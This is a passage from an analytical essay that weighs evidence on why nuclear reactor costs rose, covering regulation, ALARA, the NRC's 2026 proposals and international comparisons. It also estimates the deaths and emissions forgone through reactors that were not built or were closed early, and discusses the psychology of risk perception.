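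Regulation is the obvious candidate explanation. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had to weigh for itself the environmental effects of every plant. The case concerned Calvert Cliffs, a plant under construction on Chesapeake Bay, whose opponents worried about its effects on the bay, including the warm water it would discharge. The commission rewrote its procedures, and licensing nearly stopped for about 18 months. The number of regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the safety rules, rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. The physicist Bernard Cohen reported in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that new requirements between the early and late 1970s increased the steel in a plant by 41%, the concrete by 27%, the piping by 50% and the electrical cable by 36%.

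New requirements did the most damage when they applied to half-built plants. An engineer can move a pipe on a drawing in an afternoon, but once workers have poured concrete around it, they must tear out some of the concrete while the next crews wait. Builders made themselves vulnerable to such changes. Koomey and Hultman point out that many started construction with as little as 10% of the design complete. Utilities had also rushed into larger reactors before they had much experience with smaller ones.

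Cohen concluded that tightening regulation quadrupled the cost of a reactor. He reasoned that construction time grew from 7 years in 1971 to 12 in 1980, which roughly doubled the final cost, and that the inflation-adjusted cost of labour and materials also doubled. His conclusion holds only if regulation caused all of the delay and all of the extra labour and materials. Some of the delay was deliberate, because utilities with too much capacity had good reason to slow down, and some of the labour was wasted.

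Differences between American plants also show how much management mattered. Florida Power & Light built the second reactor at St. Lucie in about six years, from 1977 to 1983, while the NRC was rewriting its rules after Three Mile Island. Other utilities took twice as long under the same rules. Among American reactors that opened after the accident, overnight costs ranged from about $1,800 to $11,000 per kilowatt, in 2010 dollars. Local opposition and geology explain part of that range, but federal rules can explain little of it because they applied everywhere.

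### How much of the increase was regulation

The most detailed attempt to break down the increase in costs is *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), by a team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They fitted the overnight costs of 107 American plants to a standard model in which cost is proportional to x^−b, where x is the total capacity built so far. The *learning rate*, 1 − 2^−b, is the percentage by which cost falls each time that capacity doubles. Official forecasts usually assume a rate between 1% and 10%. The rate for the American plants was −115%, meaning that cost rose by a factor of 2.15 with each doubling of capacity.

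Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs also rose for each of the four standard designs that American utilities built most often. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. Capacity, regulation and interest in nuclear safety all grew during the same years, and the model cannot separate their effects, so a negative learning rate is not evidence that building reactors makes builders worse at it.

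The team then broke down the cost of one standard plant, a Westinghouse design, into 61 accounts from a government database and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision, planning and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase. Most of the extra money therefore did not go into the materials, labour and equipment for physical parts such as thicker walls and extra pumps. Writers who blame mismanagement often cite this figure, but it is also compatible with regulation raising costs, because indirect costs include the time an engineer spends documenting a weld for an inspector. The database's own account of the increase, which Eash-Gates and colleagues summarise, begins with the proliferation of safety rules and codes, followed by constant redesign in response to those rules, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale among workers.

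Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the cost of the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspectors interrupting work on site, about 30% to research and development, including new designs, and most of the rest to a decline in construction crews' performance that no rule had directly required.

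The first 30% covers a building that made up only 3–4% of the plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, though journalists and advocates sometimes quote it as regulation's share of the cost of nuclear power. It probably also understates safety's total effect on that building, because the research category includes slower work under stricter quality standards and a switch to a cooling system that needs less operator intervention in an emergency. That system required a free-standing steel shell five times as thick.

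A bigger limitation is that 80% of the containment's cost increase came after 1987, while orders had already collapsed by 1976. The study is therefore much better evidence about why reactors are still expensive than about why utilities stopped ordering them.

It does document a great waste of labour. Workers surveyed at six plants were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because tools and materials had not arrived, work areas were overcrowded or crews had conflicting schedules. The amount of steel and concrete that nuclear workers installed per hour fell five or six times as fast as in construction generally, dropping steeply between 1979 and 1980. The timing suggests that the rules after Three Mile Island contributed. But productivity was also very low at the two projects that American utilities began decades later, Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina. Crews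 there placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the industry's guidelines assume. By then Congress had reformed licensing so that a utility could get a single licence before construction, and neither project faced protests on the scale of the 1970s. Summer's owners abandoned the project in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

### Costs in other countries

Several countries built reactors without an American-style collapse. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, covers the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all those ever built. Earlier studies had concentrated on the United States and France, but this one found much milder increases in most other countries. In South Korea, costs fell by about half between the first reactors and those begun in the 2000s. Lovering and her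 co-authors, who worked with the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, concluded that rising costs are not intrinsic to the technology.

Two groups of critics replied in the same journal the next year. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected that early demonstration reactors distorted the trends, and that overnight costs leave out the interest that accumulates when construction runs late. Alexander Gilbert, Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues also criticized the treatment of financing and cost overruns. Critics doubted the Korean figures in particular, because they came from the industry and no independent body had audited them.

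The critics are right to count interest when asking what a reactor costs its owner, but Lovering and her co-authors have the stronger case for leaving it out when asking whether builders can learn, since interest rates reflect the state of the economy as much as the builder's skill. The dispute over data quality is harder to settle because, as Eash-Gates and colleagues also note, independently verified costs are largely missing for China, Japan and South Korea. Construction times are easier to check, and since 1990 all three countries have built reactors faster than the world median.

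France lies between the extremes. Its state-owned utility built 58 reactors to a few standard designs, most of them after the oil shock of 1973. Grubler estimated in 2010 that the real cost per kilowatt more than tripled over the programme. The national audit office later gained access to the utility's accounts and found a smaller increase, from about €1,070 per kilowatt at Fessenheim, the first plant in the series, to €2,060 at Chooz, one of the last. The government kept building despite large anti-nuclear protests, including one in 1977 at which a demonstrator died. France stopped ordering reactors mainly because it had more capacity than it needed.

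France began building another reactor, at Flamanville, in 2007, at a forecast cost of €3.3 billion. The utility connected it to the grid in December 2024, 12 years late, at a cost of about €13 billion. French opinion had not turned sharply against nuclear power in the meantime. The design was new, and many of the people who had built the earlier plants had retired.

Two facts complicate the comparison with South Korea's low costs: the military dictatorship that started the programme tolerated little protest, and in 2012 and 2013 investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts. But the forged certificates cannot account for most of the difference from American costs. Korean companies built the same few designs repeatedly, often at the same sites, with a single utility and an experienced workforce.

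Recent research on China supports a similar explanation. Shangwei Liu, Gang He and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that Chinese construction costs fell by about half in the early 2000s and have since stayed fairly steady at around $2,000 per kilowatt. They credit steady government support, repeated construction of standard designs and the manufacture in China of components that it used to import. Chinese companies struggled with the first American and French models they built, each of which took about nine years. Low wages and state-subsidised loans help keep Chinese costs down, and foreign researchers cannot inspect the accounts. But the unfamiliar foreign designs also benefited from low wages and subsidised loans, which suggests that repetition itself helps.

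The comparison weakens the idea that modern safety standards alone make reactors unaffordable. It is less useful for ruling out fear as a cause, because repeated building requires a steady stream of orders, and a government that can ignore its opponents can provide one more easily.

In a few countries voters or politicians stopped reactors that utilities had already built. Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf, but in November 1978 voters narrowly decided not to switch it on. Italy closed its remaining reactors after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl accident. Germany closed its last three in April 2023. These are the best examples for the second premise, because construction costs cannot have been the reason for stopping plants that needed only fuel, staff and maintenance. The collapse in American orders involved many more reactors but is a much weaker example.

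### Devanney's argument about ALARA

Jack Devanney, an engineer and critic of the linear no-threshold model (LNT), argues in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) that fear made reactors expensive through ALARA, the rule that operators keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". If no dose is free of risk, he reasons, then every reduction is worth something, and the only limit on what a regulator can demand is what the industry can afford. Suppose a reactor can produce power for 3 cents per kilowatt-hour and coal costs 5. The regulator can require another 2 cents of protection before the plant becomes uncompetitive, and will regard that as reasonable. If engineers then save a cent, the regulator can require another cent of protection, so by this reasoning nuclear power can never become cheaper than its rivals.

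The theory explains why reactor costs climbed while oil and coal prices were rising in the 1970s. It also has some support from the regulator, the NRC, which now says that people have interpreted ALARA as a demand to minimise doses "without a reasonable stopping point", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). But when the NRC earlier rejected petitions against LNT that it had received in 2015, it said that operators need only take reasonable measures, not achieve the lowest possible dose.

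Other evidence counts against it. In 1975 the NRC limited one important part of ALARA, which covered routine releases from reactors. Operators had to add equipment only if it cost less than $1,000 for each person-rem it prevented. Most of the expensive requirements of the 1970s, such as backup cooling, fire barriers and earthquake supports, dealt with accidents, and the NRC did not need ALARA to impose them. Regulators in France, South Korea and China also apply versions of ALARA, yet costs in those countries differ enormously from American ones. When cheap shale gas lowered the price of electricity after 2008, American reactors had no margin left for a regulator to take, but the cost of Vogtle kept rising.

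These objections do not rule out a weaker version of Devanney's claim. A rule with a vague limit can encourage inspectors to keep asking for more, and managers may find it easier to agree than to argue. That could add to costs without raising them to any particular level.

### The NRC's 2026 proposals

Recent changes in American policy come close to testing this weaker claim. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. The order directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and reconsider LNT and ALARA. The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, dropped ALARA from its own rules in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

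The NRC's proposal, published in July 2026, would remove ALARA from the regulations but keep the dose limits of 50 millisieverts a year for workers and 1 for the public. It would also keep LNT as the basis for those limits, because the NRC found no alternative model that had scientific consensus and was ready for use in regulation. The agency considered clarifying instead that ALARA requires only reasonable measures, but rejected that option because it expected the arguments to continue, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains.

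The NRC wants to replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which operators must do more as doses come closer to the limits. As examples, it suggests requiring radiation training for workers who expect 1 millisievert a year and individual monitoring at 5. Workers could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if their five-year average stayed below it. The level of radioactive releases at which plants must consider corrective measures would rise from 0.1 to 0.25 millisieverts a year for a member of the public. To estimate the added risk, the NRC assumes that risk is proportional to dose, which the executive order calls flawed reasoning. It estimates that 70 years at the higher level would give a person a 0.09% chance of dying of a resulting cancer, up from 0.04%.

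The NRC expects the whole package to save industry about $9.53 million a year, shared among power reactors, hospitals, universities and other users of radioactive material. Even if all of it went to the country's roughly 95 power reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year, or around a thousandth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist, told Nuclear News that the savings were "quite small" and could disappear if workers demanded higher pay for higher doses.

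This is strong evidence that ALARA's day-to-day requirements do not make existing American reactors uncompetitive, but weak evidence about how much ALARA added to the cost of building them. Their owners have already paid for the shielding, the filters, and the layouts that keep workers away from radioactive equipment, and they would not recover that money if the rules changed. Current operators would already comply with the new rule, so the estimate partly reflects how few are likely to change their practices. But on a new $10 billion reactor, design changes that cut the cost by 3% would save $300 million, more than the NRC expects the entire industry to save in 30 years.

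The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, makes a similar distinction. He does not expect major changes at large existing plants but thinks that companies designing small reactors could move faster once the requirements are clearer, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026). If new designs become much cheaper after the NRC drops ALARA, Devanney's argument will look stronger. But it will be difficult to tell whether dropping ALARA lowered the costs, because the NRC is changing so much else at once. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a separate 553-page proposal on reactor licensing, which could affect costs much more than dropping ALARA.

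The radiation rule was still only a proposal in early December 2026, although the executive order had set a deadline of 23 November for final rules. In March the agency had said it was on course to meet that deadline, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September it had moved the planned date for the radiation rule to 17 February 2027 and for the licensing rule to 26 February, as the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) shows. The first major change to reactor regulations under the order became final in October. It lets companies use test data from government demonstration reactors when they apply for a commercial licence, as *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports.

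### Fear or learning

Even if regulation caused most of the increase in American costs, the second premise would hold only if much of that regulation was out of proportion to the danger. Regulators wrote some of the most expensive rules in response to faults that nobody had noticed until a plant was running.

In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the foam around some electrical cables. The fire burned for about seven hours, damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled one reactor's emergency cooling system. Operators had to improvise to keep the core covered with water. The plant had backup systems, but their cables ran close together, so one fire could destroy several at once. The NRC later required plants to separate such cables or protect them with barriers. Rewiring a finished plant is expensive, but the fire had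 exposed a real hazard that engineers had underestimated.

In small-scale tests of emergency cooling around 1970, water that should have flooded an overheated core escaped through the simulated break instead. The tests did not closely resemble a real reactor, but they showed that the calculations behind existing designs were unreliable. Later, at Three Mile Island, operators misread a small leak and turned off the cooling themselves. Earthquakes became a more serious concern at California's Diablo Canyon plant when geologists identified a large fault a few kilometres offshore after construction had begun. In 1981 the plant's owner discovered that engineers had used the wrong drawings when they strengthened the pipes. Koomey and Hultman list this error among the events that damaged the industry's credibility.

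A real hazard does not justify every rule that addresses it. The thousands of snubbers that Nichols and Wildavsky described were meant to protect against earthquakes, but they made the piping worse in normal operation. Regulators in the 1970s seldom compared the cost of a new requirement with the risk it removed. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule that generally requires such a comparison before it orders changes to existing plants, with exceptions for measures it considers essential. Without such comparisons for the earlier rules, nobody can say what fraction of their cost was excessive. It is hard to attribute nearly all of that cost to fear, given Browns Ferry, or to prudence, given the snubbers.

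Another cost belongs to neither category. Separating cables adds little to the price of a plant that is still being designed, but it became expensive because utilities had ordered dozens of large reactors, several times bigger than any then operating, before learning what could go wrong with them. Wildavsky defended trial and error as the way technologies become safe, but it works cheaply only when people can correct the first few models before building the rest.

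## Estimates of the lives and emissions lost

Power companies burned coal and gas to generate much of the electricity that the missing reactors would have supplied. The argument's third premise is that using these fuels killed many people and released a lot of carbon dioxide. To estimate the loss, a researcher has to decide how much electricity the missing reactors would have generated, which fuel it would have replaced, and how many deaths and how much carbon dioxide result from each unit of that fuel.

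A 1-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time generates about 7.9 TWh a year. Coal plants kill about 25 people per TWh and gas plants about 3, so the reactor saves about 197 lives a year if it replaces coal but only about 24 if it replaces gas.

The hardest part to establish is which fuel the reactors would have replaced. A finished reactor costs little to run, so on a grid that already has enough plants, it replaces the output of whichever ones cost most to run, often oil or gas. But a utility that builds a reactor instead of a coal plant avoids decades of burning coal. American utilities were still building many coal plants in the 1970s and early 1980s, so coal is a reasonable assumption for reactors that would have opened then. It is less reasonable for the years after 2008, when cheap gas was forcing coal plants to close anyway.

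### Deaths that existing reactors prevented

The best-known calculation concerns reactors that did open. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), by Kharecha and Hansen, estimated that 1.84 million more people would have died if the world had used fossil fuels instead of nuclear power between 1971 and 2009. Jeffries mistook this figure for an American total. The paper also estimated that reactors had prevented greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 64 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

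Kharecha and Hansen assumed that coal would have replaced every reactor that ran at more than 65% of its capacity and that gas would have replaced the others, a mix of about 95% coal. They used European death rates of 28.7 per TWh for coal and 2.8 for gas, each of which they considered uncertain by a factor of about four in either direction. If gas had replaced all the nuclear electricity, the same rates would give about 185,000 deaths, a tenth of their estimate. The emissions estimate would fall much less, to about 36 billion tonnes. The choice of fuel therefore affects estimates of deaths far more than estimates of emissions.

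Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues criticised the calculation. In *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"*, Kharecha and Hansen (2013) denied treating nuclear power as the only major alternative to fossil fuels or picking the worst estimates for coal. Their choice of coal is sound for most of the period, because even between 2000 and 2009 renewable sources other than hydropower supplied only 2% of the world's electricity.

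A careless assumption about output can distort such a comparison as much as choosing the wrong fuel. *What if Chernobyl had been a coal burning power plant* (2026), from the campaign group WePlanet, estimates that a coal plant on the site would have killed at least 28,700 more people than the nuclear plant did, even with modern European pollution controls. That estimate is based on an output of 1,377 TWh. Chernobyl's four 1-gigawatt reactors ran for a combined 53 years or so, so they cannot have generated more than about 470 TWh. At the same death rate per TWh, a coal plant with that output would have killed about 11,500 people. This is more than the 50 to 5,000 deaths that WePlanet attributes to the accident, but fewer than the 16,000 that Cardis and colleagues predicted.

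### Three estimates for the missing reactors

Kharecha and Hansen measured a benefit that the world received. Estimating a forgone benefit also requires an assumption about how many more reactors would have opened. *Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960’s* (Lang 2017), a summary of an article in *Energies*, assumes that the industry's early growth continued to 2015. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex 2024) estimates how many reactors the United States would have without the accident at Three Mile Island. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang 2024), a preliminary draft, estimates how many the world would have without Chernobyl.

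| Study | Counterfactual | Loss of life | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang | Early growth continues worldwide | Up to 10 million deaths, 1980–2015 | 164 billion tonnes |
| Poberejsky and Gex, construction only | 188 more American reactors by 2020 | 1.23 million deaths, 1979–2020 | 31 billion tonnes |
| Poberejsky and Gex, construction and innovation | The same number of reactors, with much larger new ones | 2.3 million deaths, 1979–2020 | 55 billion tonnes |
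| Makarin and colleagues | 389 more reactors worldwide | 318 million life-years since 1986 | No estimate |

Lang's numbers come from the boldest projection. He examined construction costs in seven countries that account for 58% of all power reactors ever built. Costs fell until about 1967 as builders gained experience, then rose. Lang projected the early fall in costs and the early growth in construction forward to 2015, and concluded that reactors could now cost about a tenth of what they do.

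The early prices are a poor guide to what reactors cost to build. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen at fixed prices to win customers, and lost heavily on them. Lang's projection also in effect removes every cause of the slowdown, including weaker demand, high interest rates and bad management, so even if it were right, fear could be responsible for only part of the loss. His death rate is also high, at about 61 deaths per million tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with the 29 implied by Kharecha and Hansen's totals. At their rate, 164 billion tonnes would correspond to 4.7 million deaths.

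### Three Mile Island

Poberejsky and Gex used a method called *synthetic control* to construct an imaginary United States from a weighted average of other countries. They chose the weights so that its number of reactors before 1979 matched the real one as closely as possible, then used its later growth to estimate what would have happened without the accident. By 2020 the imaginary country had 284 reactors, compared with 96 in the real one.

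The method works only if the other countries show what the United States would have done without the accident. Poberejsky and Gex argued against using Belgium, Spain and Sweden, because construction stopped there too, and considered countries such as France, Japan and the Soviet Union suitable. But if researchers select countries because they kept building, their average will keep growing whatever effect the accident had. France and the Soviet Union also had state-run programmes that did not depend on private investors. The United States already had a glut of capacity before the accident.

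The larger estimate, 2.3 million deaths, also requires new reactors to reach about 4,000 megawatts each by 2020. The largest reactors today produce about 1,700, even though France and China kept building long after 1979. Poberejsky and Gex based the projection on patents for "obtaining energy from radioactive sources". These became much rarer after the accident, at about the time reactors stopped getting bigger. But that category mainly covers devices such as nuclear batteries. Patents on reactors and power plants belong to other categories, where patenting did not collapse.

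Without the giant reactors, the estimate is 1.23 million deaths, but it depends on a doubtful death rate. Poberejsky and Gex based the rate on an announcement by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about proposed limits on power plants' emissions. They assumed that the limits would prevent 1,300 deaths every year until 2042, which gives 40 deaths per million tonnes of carbon dioxide. But the EPA's figure of 1,300 was for 2030 alone. At Kharecha and Hansen's rate for coal, the same 31 billion tonnes would correspond to about 840,000 deaths. American coal plants were much dirtier in the 1980s than they are now, so the true rate could be higher.

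A more cautious estimate counts only reactors that utilities had already begun. According to Poberejsky and Gex, 94 American reactors were at some stage of construction when the accident happened, and utilities later cancelled 42 of them. If all 42 had opened in 1988 with a capacity of 1 gigawatt each and run 80% of the time until the end of 2020, they would have generated about 9,700 TWh. That would have prevented about 240,000 deaths and 9.5 billion tonnes of emissions if it had replaced only coal, or about 29,000 deaths and 5.2 billion tonnes if it had replaced only gas.

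These numbers are too low as estimates of the whole slowdown's effect, because they exclude other countries and every reactor that utilities would have ordered later. They are probably too high as estimates of the effect of fear, because money ran out at some of the 42 reactors and inspectors found shoddy work at others. Even so, tens of thousands of deaths would be a large loss, and the third premise can be true even if the number isn't in the millions.

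### Chernobyl and the 318 million life-years

Makarin and colleagues compared the growth in the number of operating reactors before and after the 1986 Chernobyl accident in the 34 countries that have had nuclear power. After the accident, the average country added 0.301 fewer reactors per year. Multiplying this by 34 countries and 38 years gives 389 missing reactors.

Every country learned of Chernobyl at the same time, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Anything else that slowed nuclear construction after 1986, such as cheap gas or slower growth in demand, therefore counts as an effect of the accident. Closures of old reactors also count, because the researchers measured openings minus closures. The estimate is also unstable, since adjusting for income per person raised the decline from 0.301 to 0.683 reactors a year, which would imply about 880 missing reactors.

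The problem is clearest in the American estimate. Makarin and colleagues attribute 173 missing American reactors to Chernobyl by extending the earlier trend. But utilities had placed their last orders in 1978, and the NRC issued no construction permits between 1980 and 2011. Most reactors that opened in the 1980s were the last of the 1970s orders, so openings had to fall once these were finished, even without Chernobyl. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) is therefore wrong that Chernobyl ended American reactor construction. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* calls the accident just one factor, which fits the dates better. The abstract of an earlier version of Makarin and colleagues' paper, Qian's *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (2023), emphasises longer construction delays in democracies. That effect is more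 plausible, because an accident can delay a plant that a utility has already ordered.

To estimate the loss of life, Makarin and colleagues used satellite measurements of haze from 2001 to 2020. They compared the air over the city nearest each nuclear plant before and after its first reactor started. Outside China, haze fell by almost a fifth of its average level. They converted this into a reduction in fine particles, then into longer life expectancy, and multiplied by the number of people affected. This gave an estimate of 816,058 life-years gained per plant, a number that Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* repeated beneath its headline.

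The simple calculation for a 1-gigawatt reactor gives a twelfth as many life-years saved, about 69,000, if the reactor replaces coal for 35 years and each death means ten lost years of life. Part of the gap arises because many plants have several reactors. The United States has 93 reactors at 54 plants, or 1.7 per plant. Makarin and colleagues multiplied the benefit of a whole plant by the number of missing reactors, which counts some of the benefit twice.

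The newer, higher estimates of coal's death rate could explain most of the rest. With 93 to 224 deaths per TWh and 1.7 reactors per plant, the simple calculation gives 440,000 to 1.05 million life-years for each plant. A figure of 816,058 is therefore possible where a nuclear plant replaces dirty coal plants in a crowded region. It is much less likely in the United States and Britain, which account for more than half of the 318 million life-years.

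Makarin and colleagues calculated life expectancy as if people breathed the cleaner air all their lives. Deryugina and Reif, in *The Long-run Effect of Air Pollution on Survival*, estimate that 90% of the gain in survival from permanently cleaner air comes after the age of 50. Most of the loss for someone born near a missing plant in 1990 is therefore still to come.

Another check suggests that the American total is far too high. If each death takes away ten years of life, 141 million life-years is about 14 million deaths. Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2023 that fine particles from American coal plants killed about 460,000 people aged 65 and over between 1999 and 2020. Coal pollution was worse in earlier years and also killed younger people, but not enough to bring the total near 14 million.

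Makarin and colleagues write that their estimate "should not be interpreted literally". They warn that pollution data from after 2000 may not describe the 1980s, and they leave out the harm from any meltdowns at the additional reactors. They also calculated that not building new reactors raised the risk of minor accidents, because democracies kept old reactors running instead of replacing them. By 2020, democracies' reactors were older and of earlier designs than those elsewhere. The researchers predicted the risk from each reactor's age and design rather than observing more accidents.

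### Fossil-fuel interests after the accident

The paper has better evidence on how competitors of nuclear power used the Chernobyl accident. In Britain, mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of parliament. The miners had lost a year-long strike in 1985 against a government that saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on them. After Chernobyl, members sponsored by the mining unions gave about one more anti-nuclear speech every eight months than other members, a large difference because the average member gave only one every four years. The mining unions' members did not begin speaking more about hospitals or clean water, and members sponsored by other unions did not turn against nuclear power in the same way. General concern for public safety is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

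The American evidence is more mixed. Makarin and colleagues found that campaign donations from 381 fossil-fuel companies rose by 40.5% in the 1986 election cycle, relative to donations from companies outside the energy industry. The increase narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. More of the companies gave money, but those that gave did not give significantly more each. After Chernobyl, but not before, members of Congress who received more fossil-fuel money were more likely to vote against nuclear power, especially on close votes. The money may have changed their votes, or companies may have given it to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power.

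Newspapers show a similar pattern. The researchers studied the three largest dailies in each state. A newspaper with twice the share of fossil-fuel advertising before the accident published about 20% more anti-nuclear articles after it. Fossil-fuel companies did not buy more advertising, so editors may have been protecting an existing source of income. But these newspapers may also have had more readers who worked in coal and oil, which the study does not rule out.

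This evidence suggests that fear alone may not have turned politicians against reactors, since businesses and unions with something to gain encouraged their opposition. It doesn't show that these groups stopped any reactors. The British parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, and the votes in Congress after 1986 came too late to explain why American reactor orders ended.

### Closures of working reactors

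Researchers can much more reliably measure the harm from closing a working reactor, because they know how much electricity it generated and when it stopped, and they can observe which other plants increased their output.

Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months of the Fukushima accident and two more by the end of 2017. Economic conditions had not changed suddenly, so the effects of the closures are easier to separate from other trends. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) used hourly data and a machine-learning model to predict what each German power plant would have generated had the reactors stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year, with more than 70% of that coming from about 1,100 additional deaths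 a year from air pollution.

The simple method gives a similar result. The first eight reactors had a combined capacity of 8.4 gigawatts and could have generated about 66 TWh a year. Dividing 1,100 deaths by that output gives about 17 per TWh, between the European rates for gas and coal. In the version published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2022, Jarvis and colleagues lowered their estimate of the annual cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion. They still concluded that policymakers could justify the closures only by significantly overestimating the risk or cost of a nuclear accident.

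Their model assumes that closing the reactors did not change Germany's output of renewable power. Renewable capacity more than doubled between 2010 and 2017, and if the decision to close reactors strengthened support for that expansion, the closures did less harm than the model estimates. However, Germany could have kept the reactors and used the new wind and solar power to close coal plants. The harm to the climate is less certain than the harm to health because the European Union caps total carbon emissions from power plants, so higher emissions in Germany may have meant lower emissions elsewhere. People living near the coal plants still breathed the extra pollution.

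Lucas Davis and Catherine Hausman found that after California's San Onofre nuclear plant stopped generating in 2012, gas plants in the state made up most of the lost output. Electricity became more expensive to produce and carbon emissions rose, but replacing the reactors with gas would have caused far fewer deaths than replacing them with coal.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated deaths from cold in Japan by comparing regions where electricity prices rose by different amounts after Fukushima. Households in regions with larger increases used less electricity, and more people died there in very cold weather. Their estimate of 1,280 deaths covers only the 21 largest cities, which have about 28% of the population. Scaling it up to the whole country gives about 4,500, the number that Poberejsky and Gex cite, but this assumes that people in smaller towns responded to prices as city dwellers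 did. The national figure is almost twice the 2,313 deaths that the government attributes to the evacuation.

Poberejsky and Gex also cite an estimate by Kharecha and Makiko Sato that Japan could have avoided about 23,000 air pollution deaths and 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2011 and 2017. Kharecha and Sato compared actual events with a scenario in which Japan cut its use of coal instead of nuclear power. Japan replaced much of the lost nuclear electricity with imported gas, so the shutdown itself probably caused fewer than 23,000 pollution deaths.

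The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, closed its reactors in 1985 because of safety problems. Edson Severnini reported in *Nature Energy* in 2017 that its coal plants replaced most of the lost output. This increased air pollution near those plants, and babies born in the worst-affected counties weighed less. The safety problems were real, so closing the reactors may still have been the right decision.

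## Why forgone benefits are hard to see

The argument's fourth premise is that people and governments systematically overlook the benefits they give up when they restrict a technology. Psychologists have proposed reasons why individuals might do this, and economists have proposed reasons why officials might. But if people overlook the benefits of precaution just as often, we cannot assume that societies are too cautious on balance.

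### Dread and the unknown

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked four groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students put nuclear power first, ahead of cars, handguns and smoking. Members of a business club put it eighth, and professional risk assessors put it 20th.

The League members and students estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in a normal year than anything else on the list. But when the researchers asked about a particularly disastrous year, more than a quarter of them expected nuclear power to cause at least 100,000 deaths. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths, while the other groups were also judging something else.

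Researchers had people rate 81 hazards on 18 characteristics, such as how voluntary each was and how well scientists understood it. Many of these ratings were correlated, so the researchers used a statistical method called factor analysis to reduce them to a few underlying scales. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes the two main ones. *Dread risk* is high for hazards that people consider uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. *Unknown risk* is high for hazards that seem new, invisible and slow to cause harm. Nuclear power scored near the top on dread, close to nuclear weapons, and also scored high on unknown risk. Pollution from burning coal was much nearer the middle. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

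These scales describe differences between hazards much better than differences between people. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that they explain only a modest part of why one person fears reactors and another does not. An experiment in Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* isolates the effect of the technology's reputation more directly. People supported nuclear power more when they saw only numbers for its risk, without knowing which technology they described. Some of that difference could be reasonable, since the name also brings to mind waste and weapons, which accident figures leave out.

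### Biases in judging risk

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew on experiments about several common biases to try to explain why people notice a reactor's risk but overlook the risk of the coal plant that would replace it.

One reason is the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman played people recordings of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of 99 listeners, 80 thought there were more names of the sex with the famous people. Most people can name Chernobyl, but coal pollution produces no comparable event, because doctors record its victims as dying of heart or lung disease. Sunstein adds that the French, who rely heavily on reactors, have no serious accident of their own to remember.

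People also dislike losing something more than they like gaining it, which psychologists call *loss aversion*. Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to half the students in a class. The typical owner wanted about $5.25 to give up a mug, while the typical student without one would pay less than $3. A reactor accident would be a new loss, but deaths from coal smoke are already happening, so preventing them feels like a gain and people give it less weight.

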